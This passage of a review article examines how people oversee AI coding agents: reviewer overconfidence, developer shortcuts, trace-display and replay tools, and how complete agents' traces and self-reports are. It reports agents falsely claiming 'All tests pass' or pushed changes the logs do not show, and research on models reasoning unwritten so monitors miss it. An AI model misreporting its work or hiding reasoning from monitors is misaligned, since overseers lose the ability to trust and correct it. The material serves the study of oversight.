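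### Confident and wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants rated how sure they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 (79%) of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who fixed the defect were hardly more confident than those who didn't. Average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.5 on every task, whether one or nine of 12 participants caught the defect.

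Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, averaging 4.1 for the defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they didn't. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten gave the higher rating to the one they fixed. A rating was informative only when compared with that person's usual ratings, since people who claimed to be thorough in general did not check more than others. A team could therefore learn more by asking reviewers whether they checked a result as carefully as usual than by asking how sure they are.

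Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) report the same overconfidence in a larger group in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. In their study, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, judged assertions that a language model had written for short functions. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition the function's output must meet. The programmers accepted 74% of the right assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

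One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion kept any repeats from the first list, so for the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it would require the answer 1, 1 instead of 1. Only 10% of programmers rejected it, while 92% accepted the correct version. The wrong assertion sorts the result and checks that each element is in both lists, as it should, and a programmer would notice the flaw only by trying an example with a repeated number.

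If half of all assertions were wrong, 59% of the ones these programmers approved would be right. Their approval is an even weaker signal than approval in the third Magentic-UI study, partly because they also rejected about a quarter of the good assertions. They had only a few lines to read each time and no history to reconstruct, so the length of agent traces can't be the only reason people miss errors.

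Kaufman and colleagues also tested whether explanations help. On average, adding a comment in plain English did not improve accuracy, even when the comment was correct. Accuracy was lowest when the comment left out part of the assertion's meaning. People judged 54% of assertions correctly with such a comment and 63% with no comment, though this difference may be chance. The statistically reliable findings were that incomplete comments led to lower accuracy than exact ones and to higher confidence than no comment. This matters for agents because any summary of a long run has to leave things out.

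More experienced programmers did no better than less experienced ones, whereas they did better in *Looks Fine to Me*. The tasks may explain the difference, because fixing a function requires more programming skill than accepting or rejecting a line.

### Does taking longer help?

People who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who didn't spent 5.8. This difference doesn't show that reviewers should slow down, because the times include fixing the defect and testing the new code, which only people who had found it needed to do. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study didn't fix anything, and the difference was much smaller. They took 123 seconds to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. Some of that extra time may also have come after they suspected an error, because they often worked through an example to confirm it. In the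 third Magentic-UI study, people took about as long to accept a wrong output as to reject one.

How people spent their time probably matters more. *Looks Fine to Me* recorded keyboard and cursor activity, and people who fixed a defect spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't. Those who fixed one may have been reading or thinking about unusual cases. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate the two groups, so a company probably couldn't detect careless reviewing with a smartwatch.

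### How long a warning lasts

A visible failure might remind people that the agent can be wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this by varying the order of the tasks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between.

A single success could plausibly be enough to restore people's trust, which would fit older research on automation that found people monitor reliable machines less closely. But the second figure comes from only six people, and one more success would have doubled it. Different tasks also tended to appear in different positions, although the difference between the figures remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, people fixed about 40% of silent defects, whether the defects came before or after the visible failure in a round.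 The experiment gives a reason to study how the effect of warnings fades, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how fast.

Feedback produced a stronger result. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions were correct. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent, and they recognized more of the defects that their tests exposed. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, concluded that the questions might contain traps and tested more carefully from then on. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

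The reviewers' confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Feedback made them better at finding defects but not at knowing when they had missed one. The experimenters could give this feedback because they knew the right answers, which most organizations don't. Real failures may also be much rarer than one task in three, which would give reviewers fewer reminders to stay suspicious.

### Supervising the agent while it works

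A person could also step in before the run ends. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that simulated everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

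Three of the six plans were flawed, and most people trusted them anyway. The researchers scored whether people's trust matched the quality of the plan, from 0 to 1. The groups scored between 0.75 and 0.97 on the good plans but between 0.03 and 0.27 on the flawed ones, as we would expect if people trusted nearly every plan. Letting people edit the plan did not improve these scores overall.

The experiment's best evidence that step-by-step supervision can work came from a task where the plan was fine but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the instructions. About 23% of people who could correct each action ended up with the right result, compared with about 5% of those who could only watch. Even so, more than three quarters of the supervisors let the wrong itinerary through.

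Supervision also had drawbacks. In one of the tasks with a good plan, the agent succeeded for 95% of the people who left everything to it, but for only 75% of those who could edit only the plan, because some of their edits made the plan worse. People who supervised both the plan and the actions found the work more demanding. On average across the six tasks, none of the four arrangements was significantly better than the others.

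Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of dividing work between a person and an agent, with 48 people on live websites. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they did not help people nearly as much in stopping such an action once it was visible on the screen. No strategy was best on every measure of how people felt about the agent.

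This fits the results for flawed plans, because being able to intervene is of little use to people who see no reason to. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' interviews suggest that people stepped in when a risky moment seemed to call for a decision. The aquarium agent could have created such a moment by stopping to ask whether to estimate the missing youth price. But an agent that asks about every assumption would soon frustrate users, and participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted such questions bundled into a single interruption. The designer then has to predict which assumptions will matter to the user, and the three people who noticed the guessed price disagreed even about which day's ticket to use.

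## What do reviewers read in practice, and what does it leave out?

The people in these experiments had agreed to check an agent's work and knew researchers were watching how well they did. Developers who use agents every day have other work to do, so they read only parts of the record, and the parts they choose limit which faults they can find.

### Before and after the run

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

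Much of their oversight happened before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, blocked the agent from deleting certain things, worked out a plan with it, and split large tasks into small ones they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked for its reasoning. Three mentioned indirect warning signs, such as a run that took unusually long.

The researchers suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small and the agents finished quickly. Watching also had little benefit. One developer found that better instructions did not get an agent back on track, so the developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

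The developers did most of their checking after the run, and they checked more carefully when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Careful review was slow because the developers hadn't written the code, and they had to start over after every correction because the agent might have changed something else.

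### Four shortcuts

To keep up, the developers relied on four shortcuts.

Several reviewers treated the agent's plan as a description of what it had done. One said they looked at the plan and didn't care what happened between it and the result. But agents often depart from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans with recorded actions in 2,646 coding sessions and found that agents dropped about 28% of the planned steps on average. Departing from the plan did not make the developer more likely to change the agent's code later, so many of the dropped steps were probably harmless. Still, a reader who has seen only the plan can't tell which steps the agent dropped.

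Many developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was right. One asked the agent to run the tests and show the results, which were quicker to read than the code. Another argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code. Several added that this depends on the quality of the tests. The experiment with silent defects supports them, since participants left most of the defects in place when the faulty code passed the supplied checks. Test results are even weaker evidence if the developer sees only the agent's statement that the tests passed.

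Developers usually coped with the volume by skimming. One looked over the names of the methods the agent had written and asked about any that seemed unnecessary. Another spot-checked for important files the agent had missed. Skimming can catch faults like these, but it will probably miss a wrong number in a line that looks sensible.

Developers tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed. Someone who doesn't know a language can't easily tell correct code from code that only looks correct, and two agents may agree because they have made the same mistake.

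A reviewer using any of the four shortcuts would miss the wrong total in the invented travel trace. The plan is sensible, the agent's arithmetic check succeeds, and only a harmless error message stands out. Someone from outside the finance department wouldn't know that teams sometimes resubmit their figures.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness, because agents produce more than people can read. At first, one of the researchers saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as ways of coping. They settled the disagreement by looking at why the developers took the shortcuts.

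The reviewers are right that they need some shortcut, since experts took about half an hour to find the error in a fairly short run, and nobody will spend that long on every small task. But a shortcut can still miss most faults, and interviews can't measure how many it misses. Relying on tests seems the most defensible of the four shortcuts because a test at least compares the result with something, whereas trusting the agent when the subject is unfamiliar adds no evidence.

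Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 described their own habits. They mostly delegated small tasks, so the study also provides little evidence about how people oversee an agent that works for hours.

### Where attention goes

*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar picture, though from a very small sample. The study observed four engineers at a software company in the Philippines as they used an agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files. The engineers' experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten years.

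All four paid close attention during planning. Three checked the files in the folder before they started, and three read the planning conversation carefully. Once the agent began to write and run code, two looked away from the screen until the agent produced a result or a question. A third declined to read the output, which is where the paper's title comes from. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

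This doesn't show that they would have missed a fault, because someone can check a script well without counting its functions, and the researchers had not planted an error for them to find. The engineer who refused to read everything still noticed that the output was inconsistent, and kept giving the agent clearer instructions until the result was right. Checking the output can be enough when the fault is visible there. The study suggests that attention falls during a run, but it had only four participants, one task and no comparison group, so it can't measure by how much.

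### The right number from the wrong method

Checking only the output misses a bad method that happens to produce a good result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) describes such a case from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged the results. Instead, it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work.

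Suppose an agent has to report the average speed of three flies but looks only at the second one. If the flies move at 8, 10 and 12 millimetres per second, it reports 10, which is correct. If the next three move at 4, 10 and 13, it still reports 10, but the average is 9. The first run contains a fault without a failure, and a reviewer who approves it also approves the method that fails in the second.

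The laboratory's lead researcher described a different problem in a task that labelled whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this attaches every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

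The researcher could check this task quickly by plotting the positions of a left and a right leg. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. With this plot, someone who knows flies can reject a badly wrong analysis in seconds, but a one-frame shift would be too small to see. Skimming works better for people who know what to look for, but even they need to check the calls that moved the data.

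Passi and Singh also describe a run in which Magentic-One, the multi-agent system whose runs appear in Who&When, exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The log was 7,230 words long, and reading all of it would take about half an hour at a normal pace.

These cases come from one laboratory, and there is no count of how often such problems occur. The laboratory's staff evaluated agents as their job, so they had more reason than most users to read the traces. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

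### How much the closing message covers

Many users start with the self-report, the agent's closing message describing what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much these messages contain, using 5,851 sessions that developers had recorded while working on their own projects. The sessions included 355,942 tool calls.

The first measure is omission, the share of the agent's actions that the report doesn't refer to. Write *L* for the logged actions and *R* for the claims in the report. Then

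Om(*L*, *R*) = 1 − (number of actions in *L* that a claim in *R* matches) / (number of actions in *L*).

In the travel trace, the agent takes six actions if we count each of steps 2 to 7 as one. The closing message mentions only the check in step 7, so omission is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. This measure gives every action equal weight, regardless of how much it matters. If the message had instead mentioned only that the agent used the original June file, omission would still be 83%, but a reader who knew about the corrected file would see the fault immediately.

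Across 5,115 sessions, the reports left out an average of 90.6% of the actions. In the median session, they left out about 95%.

Much of this is because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match at most one action, so four claims could cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or about 7%. Even a claim such as "I updated all twelve files" would count as matching only one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report covering everything would be as long as the log, which nobody would want.

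For the second measure, the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of action types, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command. They scored the list with

F₁ = 2*m* / (*g* + *n*),

where *m* is the number of listed actions that match the log, *g* is the number the model listed and *n* is the number in the log. A perfect list scores 1. The average was 0.20, which the paper describes as recovering about a fifth of the log.

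This score also depends heavily on length. A model that listed four actions from a 59-action log and got all four right would score 8/63, or 0.13, close to the observed median of 0.14. The researchers had also told the model not to add actions just because an agent would probably have taken them. An experienced developer could reconstruct more by assuming, for example, that an agent read a file before editing it, but this would still be a guess based on what agents usually do, which is a poor way to find out what went wrong in a particular run.

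The reports hardly differed between good and bad sessions. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a reviewer can't judge how well a session went by how much its report includes.

### "All tests pass"

False claims in these reports are more serious than omissions. About a third of the claims described an outcome, such as a bug being fixed, rather than an action. The researchers checked some claims against the logs by hand. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass," but according to the log, it had read files and searched for text in the test files without ever running a test. In another, the agent reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no command that would have done so.

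Other claims were true. One agent reported that it had resolved a merge and committed the result, and it had in fact merged the two versions, looked for conflicts, edited three files and made the commit. The true and false claims are worded equally confidently, and a reader can tell them apart only by looking for the matching tool call in the trace.

The study can't establish how many claims are false. The researchers used simple rules to match claims that named a file or command, and asked a language model to judge most of the rest. They then compared the model's verdicts with hand coding on 99 claims.

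| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coding: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Hand coding: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the human coder agreed on 55 claims, or 56%, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.185. The model accepted far too many claims, as the human coder rejected 37 of the 66 it accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims lacked support. The hand-coded sample can't be used to estimate that share either, because it included only claims that the rules couldn't match, chosen to cover each type of verdict.

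The model's leniency matters to anyone who plans to have a language model check self-reports. A judge that accepts "All tests pass" because the log mentions test files will approve the claims that most need checking.

### Do reports follow the plan or the work?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports describe what the agent did or what it had planned to do. Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file, then edits a second one and stops without running the tests. If it reports that it read the settings, edited them and ran the tests, the report matches its plan more closely than its actions.

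To measure this, the researchers reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of action types. They calculated

Rep = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|,

where LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in both sequences in the same order, and |*R*| is the number of actions in the report. In the example, all three reported actions are in the plan and two are in the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan.

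The median index across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the index rose as the agent's actions departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. When agents abandoned most of their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than what they had done. The relationship remained after the researchers allowed for the lengths of the three sequences.

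However, part of it follows from how the index is calculated. The index can be positive only if the agent departs from the plan, because when the agent carries out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log.

How the researchers classified actions may also contribute to the apparent drift. They sorted plans and reports by their wording, but tool calls by tool name and command. Their scheme puts searching under "read", yet the log labels the text searches in the "All tests pass" session "execute". If an agent planned to search the tests, did so with a command and reported it accurately, it could therefore look as if it had abandoned its plan and then described the plan instead of the work. The drift is plausible and consistent with the false claims about tests, but this study doesn't establish how large it is.

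All the sessions involved coding, and 83% came from one product, Claude Code. The researchers also did not test whether people who read only the report miss more failures than people who read the log.

### Is the full trace complete?

A reviewer who distrusts the closing message can check the trace, but the trace is also incomplete. The experts who labelled failed runs found that it may lack the exact text the model received. It may also contain very little of the model's reasoning. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions included separate reasoning entries, and half of these entries were no longer than 40 characters, which suggests that the product had stored summaries.

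Even complete written reasoning may omit some of the thinking that led to an action. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the AI Security Institute's tests of new models before release. It concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

One of these tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. Difficulty was measured by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the earlier models in the test was about 6 minutes.

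So an agent can do a good deal of thinking between one trace entry and the next without recording it. If the travel agent wrote nothing about the two June files before it opened the older one, it may have overlooked the corrected file, or it may have considered both and chosen wrongly. Reviewers could more safely assume that an older model would write out some of its working for a difficult decision.

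OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning (their "chain of thought"). Some changes to a model's internal design also helped. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better tend to do more unwritten reasoning.

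If this is right, the problem will probably grow, because developers have other reasons to improve text prediction. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for overseeing models as they become more intelligent, though it calls both of its measures imperfect proxies. The tests measure what models can do without writing, but they don't show how much planning agents leave unwritten in everyday work, where they are free to write it down.

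Training could also change what a model writes in its reasoning. If a developer penalizes every mention of a shortcut there, the model may learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it may take just as many and stop writing about them.

A reviewer comparing traces from before and after such training would see fewer admitted shortcuts whether or not the model had improved. To find out whether it had, the reviewer would have to check what the model did.

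### What to trust first

The recorded tool calls and their results are the most trustworthy part of a trace, because the harness logs them as they happen and they don't depend on the agent's account of its own work. If an agent claims that all tests pass, a reviewer can look for the call that ran them, read the output, and check that the agent didn't change the code afterwards.

Tool calls and results have limits too. Agents write many of the scripts they run, so a line reading "all checks passed" may come from the agent's own code. A result shows only what the tool returned, which may be an outdated file. The finished file, website or database is better evidence than the trace of whether the run succeeded.

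The agent's written reasoning is most useful as a source of leads. If an agent writes that it couldn't find a price and will estimate one, the reviewer knows where to look. Such an admission is much more informative than a statement that everything went well, but its absence means little. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed estimated that their agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and sounded just as confident in those cases.

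The closing message is best read last, or as a list of claims to check against the calls. Even a claim that passes this check may be little evidence that the result is correct. The travel agent reports that it checked the total, and step 7 shows that it did, but the total is still wrong.

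## Which ways of showing and replaying a trace help reviewers?

To rely on the recorded tool calls, a reviewer first has to find the ones that matter. Some tools make this easier by condensing a trace into labelled steps or having a language model explain the failure. Others let the reviewer change a step and run the agent again. Researchers have tested a few of these tools on people, most of whom knew that something had gone wrong. The results therefore concern finding and explaining faults, and provide little evidence about whether the tools help reviewers notice failures.

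### Folding a trace into labelled steps

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) shows a coding agent's trace as two chat conversations side by side, one with the prompts and the model's replies and the other with the tool calls and their results. A language model summarizes each message in one sentence, and the reader can open the full text behind any summary. The summarizing model also receives the previous message so that it can leave out repeated text. After every tool call, AgentStepper saves the state of the code and shows what changed.

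*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool that divides a coding agent's run into cards, one for each subtask. Each card contains a flowchart of the agent's actions. An icon shows the type of action, the size of a node shows how long it took, and failed actions are red. Clicking on a node opens the matching part of the log. The researchers had interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted summaries written by the agent and preferred displays based on what it had done.

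*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) splits each step into a thought, an action and a result, and labels the links between them. For example, if a test fails and the agent's next thought draws the wrong conclusion from it, the link is labelled "misinterpretation". In the invented travel trace, the note about the corrected June file had no effect on the agent's next step, so the label "no influence" would fit that link. Filtering for that label would lead a reader to the best clue in the trace, whereas a display that colours failed actions red would highlight the harmless script error.

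But somebody has to assign the labels. Sajadi and colleagues mention an earlier project that took months to label 14,000 such links in 120 traces. To evaluate TraceView, they asked five computer science researchers to try it on a sample trace and rate it. The median rating for making traces easier to scan was 5 out of 5, but ratings for whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5. The study didn't measure accuracy or time.

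SeaView, a tool that Bula, Pujar and colleagues (2025) built at IBM, helps developers compare runs. It separates runs that failed because of a lost connection or a crashed environment from those in which the agent made a mistake, and it shows which tasks an agent solved before a change but not after it. The team described these features to ten researchers and developers and asked about their past work. Eight had checked their own experiments for setup failures, which took an average of 15 minutes per experiment, and six had written scripts to help. These answers show that people want the information, but nobody completed a timed task with SeaView.

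*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lines up repeated runs of the same task at shared milestones, such as the point where the agent has obtained a database's structure. A developer can then see where a failed run diverged from a successful one, even if the two used different tools to reach the same milestone. The evidence is a case study and expert interviews.

### Twelve people with AgentStepper

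Hutter and Pradel tested AgentStepper on six computer science students and six PhD candidates. Half used the tool, and the other half read the console output and log files in an ordinary code editor. Everyone worked on finished traces, so the study didn't test AgentStepper's controls for pausing and changing a live run.

In the first task, participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which an agent added income tracking to a personal finance program and then got stuck repeating the same edit. Median scores were similar, at 67% with AgentStepper and 64% without it.

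In each of the other two tasks, participants had 12 minutes to find a bug in the software that ran the agent. They knew there was one. In one trace, the agent's changes never reached the code, although the tool reported success. In the other, the agent could not connect to the container it was supposed to work in.

| Task | With AgentStepper | With log files |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that never reached the code | 3 of 5 found the bug | 1 of 6 |
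| Failed connection to the container | 3 of 5 found the bug | 1 of 6 |

(The researchers excluded one AgentStepper user who already knew the two agents.) The paper calls these differences statistically significant, but that is doubtful with so few people. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about one time in five on each task. Pooling the tasks gives 6 of 10 against 2 of 12, which looks stronger but counts each person twice.

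The first bug shows how the tool could help. The log contained a success message, but AgentStepper's record of the code showed no change. So the benefit probably came from extra evidence, not just a tidier layout.

AgentStepper users also reported less frustration, averaging 2.4 out of 7 against 5.4 without the tool. Lower frustration affects whether people will keep using a tool, but it doesn't show that they find more faults. Confidence may not show this either, since programmers who judged AI-written assertions were about as confident when they judged wrongly as when they judged correctly.

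### Ten questions about ten excerpts

VibeTrace produced a clearer result on easier tasks. Yan, Lei and colleagues took ten excerpts from real coding sessions and wrote one multiple-choice question for each, about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Twenty people with experience of coding agents each answered five questions using VibeTrace's display and five using the ordinary log of OpenCode, the agent VibeTrace is built on.

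Every participant used both displays, and each display had 100 answers. Participants answered 95 correctly with VibeTrace and 76 with the log. They took an average of 44 seconds with VibeTrace and 100 seconds with the log. Both differences were statistically significant.

However, 100 seconds is only enough to read about 400 words at a normal pace. The participants were looking things up in excerpts, and when they were asked about the cause of an error, they learned from the question that there was one. The result is good evidence that the display helps people find a known kind of information quickly, but it doesn't show that they would notice an outdated input file in a complete run.

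In a separate study, eight experts used VibeTrace for two assigned tasks, a data analysis and a web application, and the researchers then invited them to try it in their own work. They liked it but generally didn't read a whole trace. They started with the conversation, then opened the details of a part that interested them. For their own project, one expert asked an agent to compare two ways of building a chat interface and present the results as a web page. VibeTrace showed three errors in red. The first, a search tool's usage limit, was harmless because later searches worked. The other two occurred because the agent had no tool for writing files, so it never produced the page.

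Red markings worked well here because the failure had caused error messages. Even so, one of the three markings was a false lead, and the user learned the root cause from the agent's closing summary.

### Explanations written from the trace

A written explanation of a failure can save a reviewer from reading the trace. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) presents a system that produces these explanations in three stages. A language model first assigns the failure to one of five categories, such as misunderstanding the task or running out of attempts. The system then draws a flowchart of the run. Finally, a language model explains the root cause and suggests fixes.

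Ten software developers and ten people in other roles, such as product managers and designers, each examined three runs that they knew had failed. They had only the raw trace for one, the trace plus an explanation from a chatbot they chose for another, and the full output of Joshi's system for the third.

| Measure | Raw trace | Chatbot explanation | Joshi's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause accuracy, developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
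| Root cause accuracy, others | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Minutes to understand, developers | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Minutes to understand, others | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Confidence out of 7, developers | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Confidence out of 7, others | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

A chatbot's explanations raised the developers' accuracy by 26 points, and the specialised system added another 21. More than half of the improvement therefore came from having any explanation, so teams could get much of the benefit by using a chatbot, without building anything.

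The experiment's design also favoured explanations, because participants could score well by repeating the root cause given in the system's report. A correct report should help in this way, but the study didn't test how people respond to a wrong one. The classifier behind the reports chose the right category for 26 of 32 failures, but Joshi had used those same failures to define the categories. A wrong category would probably produce a convincing explanation of the wrong problem. Deceptive repairs misled most programmers in an earlier experiment, and a checklist based on the agent's own account made reviewers more confident when they approved wrong results.

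The runs were also short, with the agent writing small functions under a limit of one to ten rounds. In 18 of the 32 failures, it reached that limit without making progress, which a harness can record without a language model. The paper's data are also inconsistent. One table lists a single planning failure, but the discussion gives planning failures as 43.8% of all failures. The direction of the results is plausible, but the percentages need replication.

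### Pausing, editing and rerunning

Some tools now offer debugger controls for agents. AgentStepper can stop a live run before and after each model query or tool call. The developer can then edit the prompt, the model's reply, the tool call or its result. In the travel example, a developer could add a sentence about the corrected file to the folder listing and see whether the agent opens that file.

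AGDebugger, which Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, also lets people go back to an earlier point in the run:

1. Before each message, AGDebugger saves the state of every agent, including the page that a browsing agent has open.
2. The developer chooses an earlier message and edits it.
3. AGDebugger restores the saved states and sends the edited message.
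4. The agents continue from there, and a diagram shows the old and new runs in parallel columns.

The researchers tested it on two failed runs of Magentic-One, with 71 and 90 messages. One was the run about presidents' birthplaces. In the other, the agents had to find how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The correct answer is 519, but the agents misread a table of statistics and tended to default to a famous player.

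Six people, all graduate students or research scientists at Microsoft, first looked for the errors. They had the correct and incorrect answers, and 15 minutes per run. Each used AGDebugger for one run, and a version without the diagram or the ability to reset and rerun the agents for the other. The full version didn't measurably improve their descriptions of the errors, though five of the six preferred it. They spent about ten of the 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit.

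Eight other people then received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the correct answer. They made 24 edits, and two people succeeded. Most often (14 times), they made an instruction more specific. The two who succeeded both edited early messages. One told the agents to sort the table before reading it, and the other told them to use code instead of searching the web. Later edits often had little visible effect, perhaps because all the earlier messages were still in the model's context.

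Participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 on average, but they were often unsure whether an edit had worked. Even the two successes could have been due to chance. Epperson and colleagues say that the agents consistently failed these tasks, but if restarting them with no useful change succeeded 5% of the time, 24 restarts would produce at least two successes about a third of the time.

A successful edit doesn't necessarily show where the fault is either. If a reviewer writes the solution into a message, the agent may succeed regardless of what went wrong earlier. Telling the agents to sort the table helped them get past a difficulty, but a developer would still have to decide whether to change the instructions, the browsing agent or the way it reads tables.

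### Reruns as a test of a suspicion

Replay is still valuable because it can show which event caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who only reads a finished trace can't distinguish an event that caused the failure from one that merely occurred in the same run. In the travel example, rerunning the task with a different file in step 3 would change the total, but rerunning it with only the column name in step 4 corrected would not.

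A fair test also needs reruns in which nothing changes. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include them in a benchmark for language models that diagnose failed runs. The benchmark restores the run to just before step *t*, replaces the agent's action *a* with a new action *a*′, and lets the agent continue *k* times. It then does the same with the original action. The effect of the change is

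ρ(*t*, *a*′) = *S*(*t*, *a*′) / *k* − *S*(*t*, *a*) / *k*,

where *S* is the number of successful continuations and *k* is 5.

The comparison makes a big difference. The benchmark contains 62 failed runs averaging 66 steps. Canale and Soulis chose failures that rarely became successes when the agent restarted at its first irreversible action, but restarting at a random step with nothing changed still succeeded 27.7% of the time. A reviewer who made a useless edit and reran the agent once would often have thought the edit worked.

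In one of these runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its final email was missing or incomplete. Language models proposed these changes, among others:

| Change | Successes with the change | Successes without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |
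| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |

The result for step 43 is fairly convincing, since a useless change would produce a gap that large in its favour only about 2% of the time. For step 34 the chance is about 8%, so a careful reviewer would want more reruns. If both changes do help, a successful rerun shows that a step was a good place to intervene, but not that it was the only one. *DoVer* also found that several changes could each make the same failed task succeed.

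Replay may be most useful for checking where a failure happened. *VERSE* (2026) reran recorded coding traces in fresh copies of their environments and found that a trace alone is a much better guide to the type of failure than to its location. It counts a repair only if a second rerun also succeeds.

### Where replay breaks

To restore the starting point for a replay, AGDebugger saves the address of a web page and the position on it, but not everything running in the page or on the website's server. If the website has changed since the first run, the agent resumes from a different state. Canale and Soulis avoided this by simulating an online retailer's back office and checking that the simulation reproduced every recorded result exactly.

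Hidden state can make a rerun differ from the original even when no website is involved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a model. Five restored copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The restored copies did not keep the original run's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Saving that position fixed the problem. The final grade was the same every time, so the differences may not matter much in practice, but a developer who compared only the restored copies would have missed them.

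**Irreversible actions.** Rerunning an agent from an earlier step could repeat an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email. Reviewers can safely rerun an agent that issues refunds or messages customers only if its tools act on a simulated copy of the real systems. Deleting a mistake from the agent's history doesn't undo its effects on files or accounts, so the replay tool has to restore those too.

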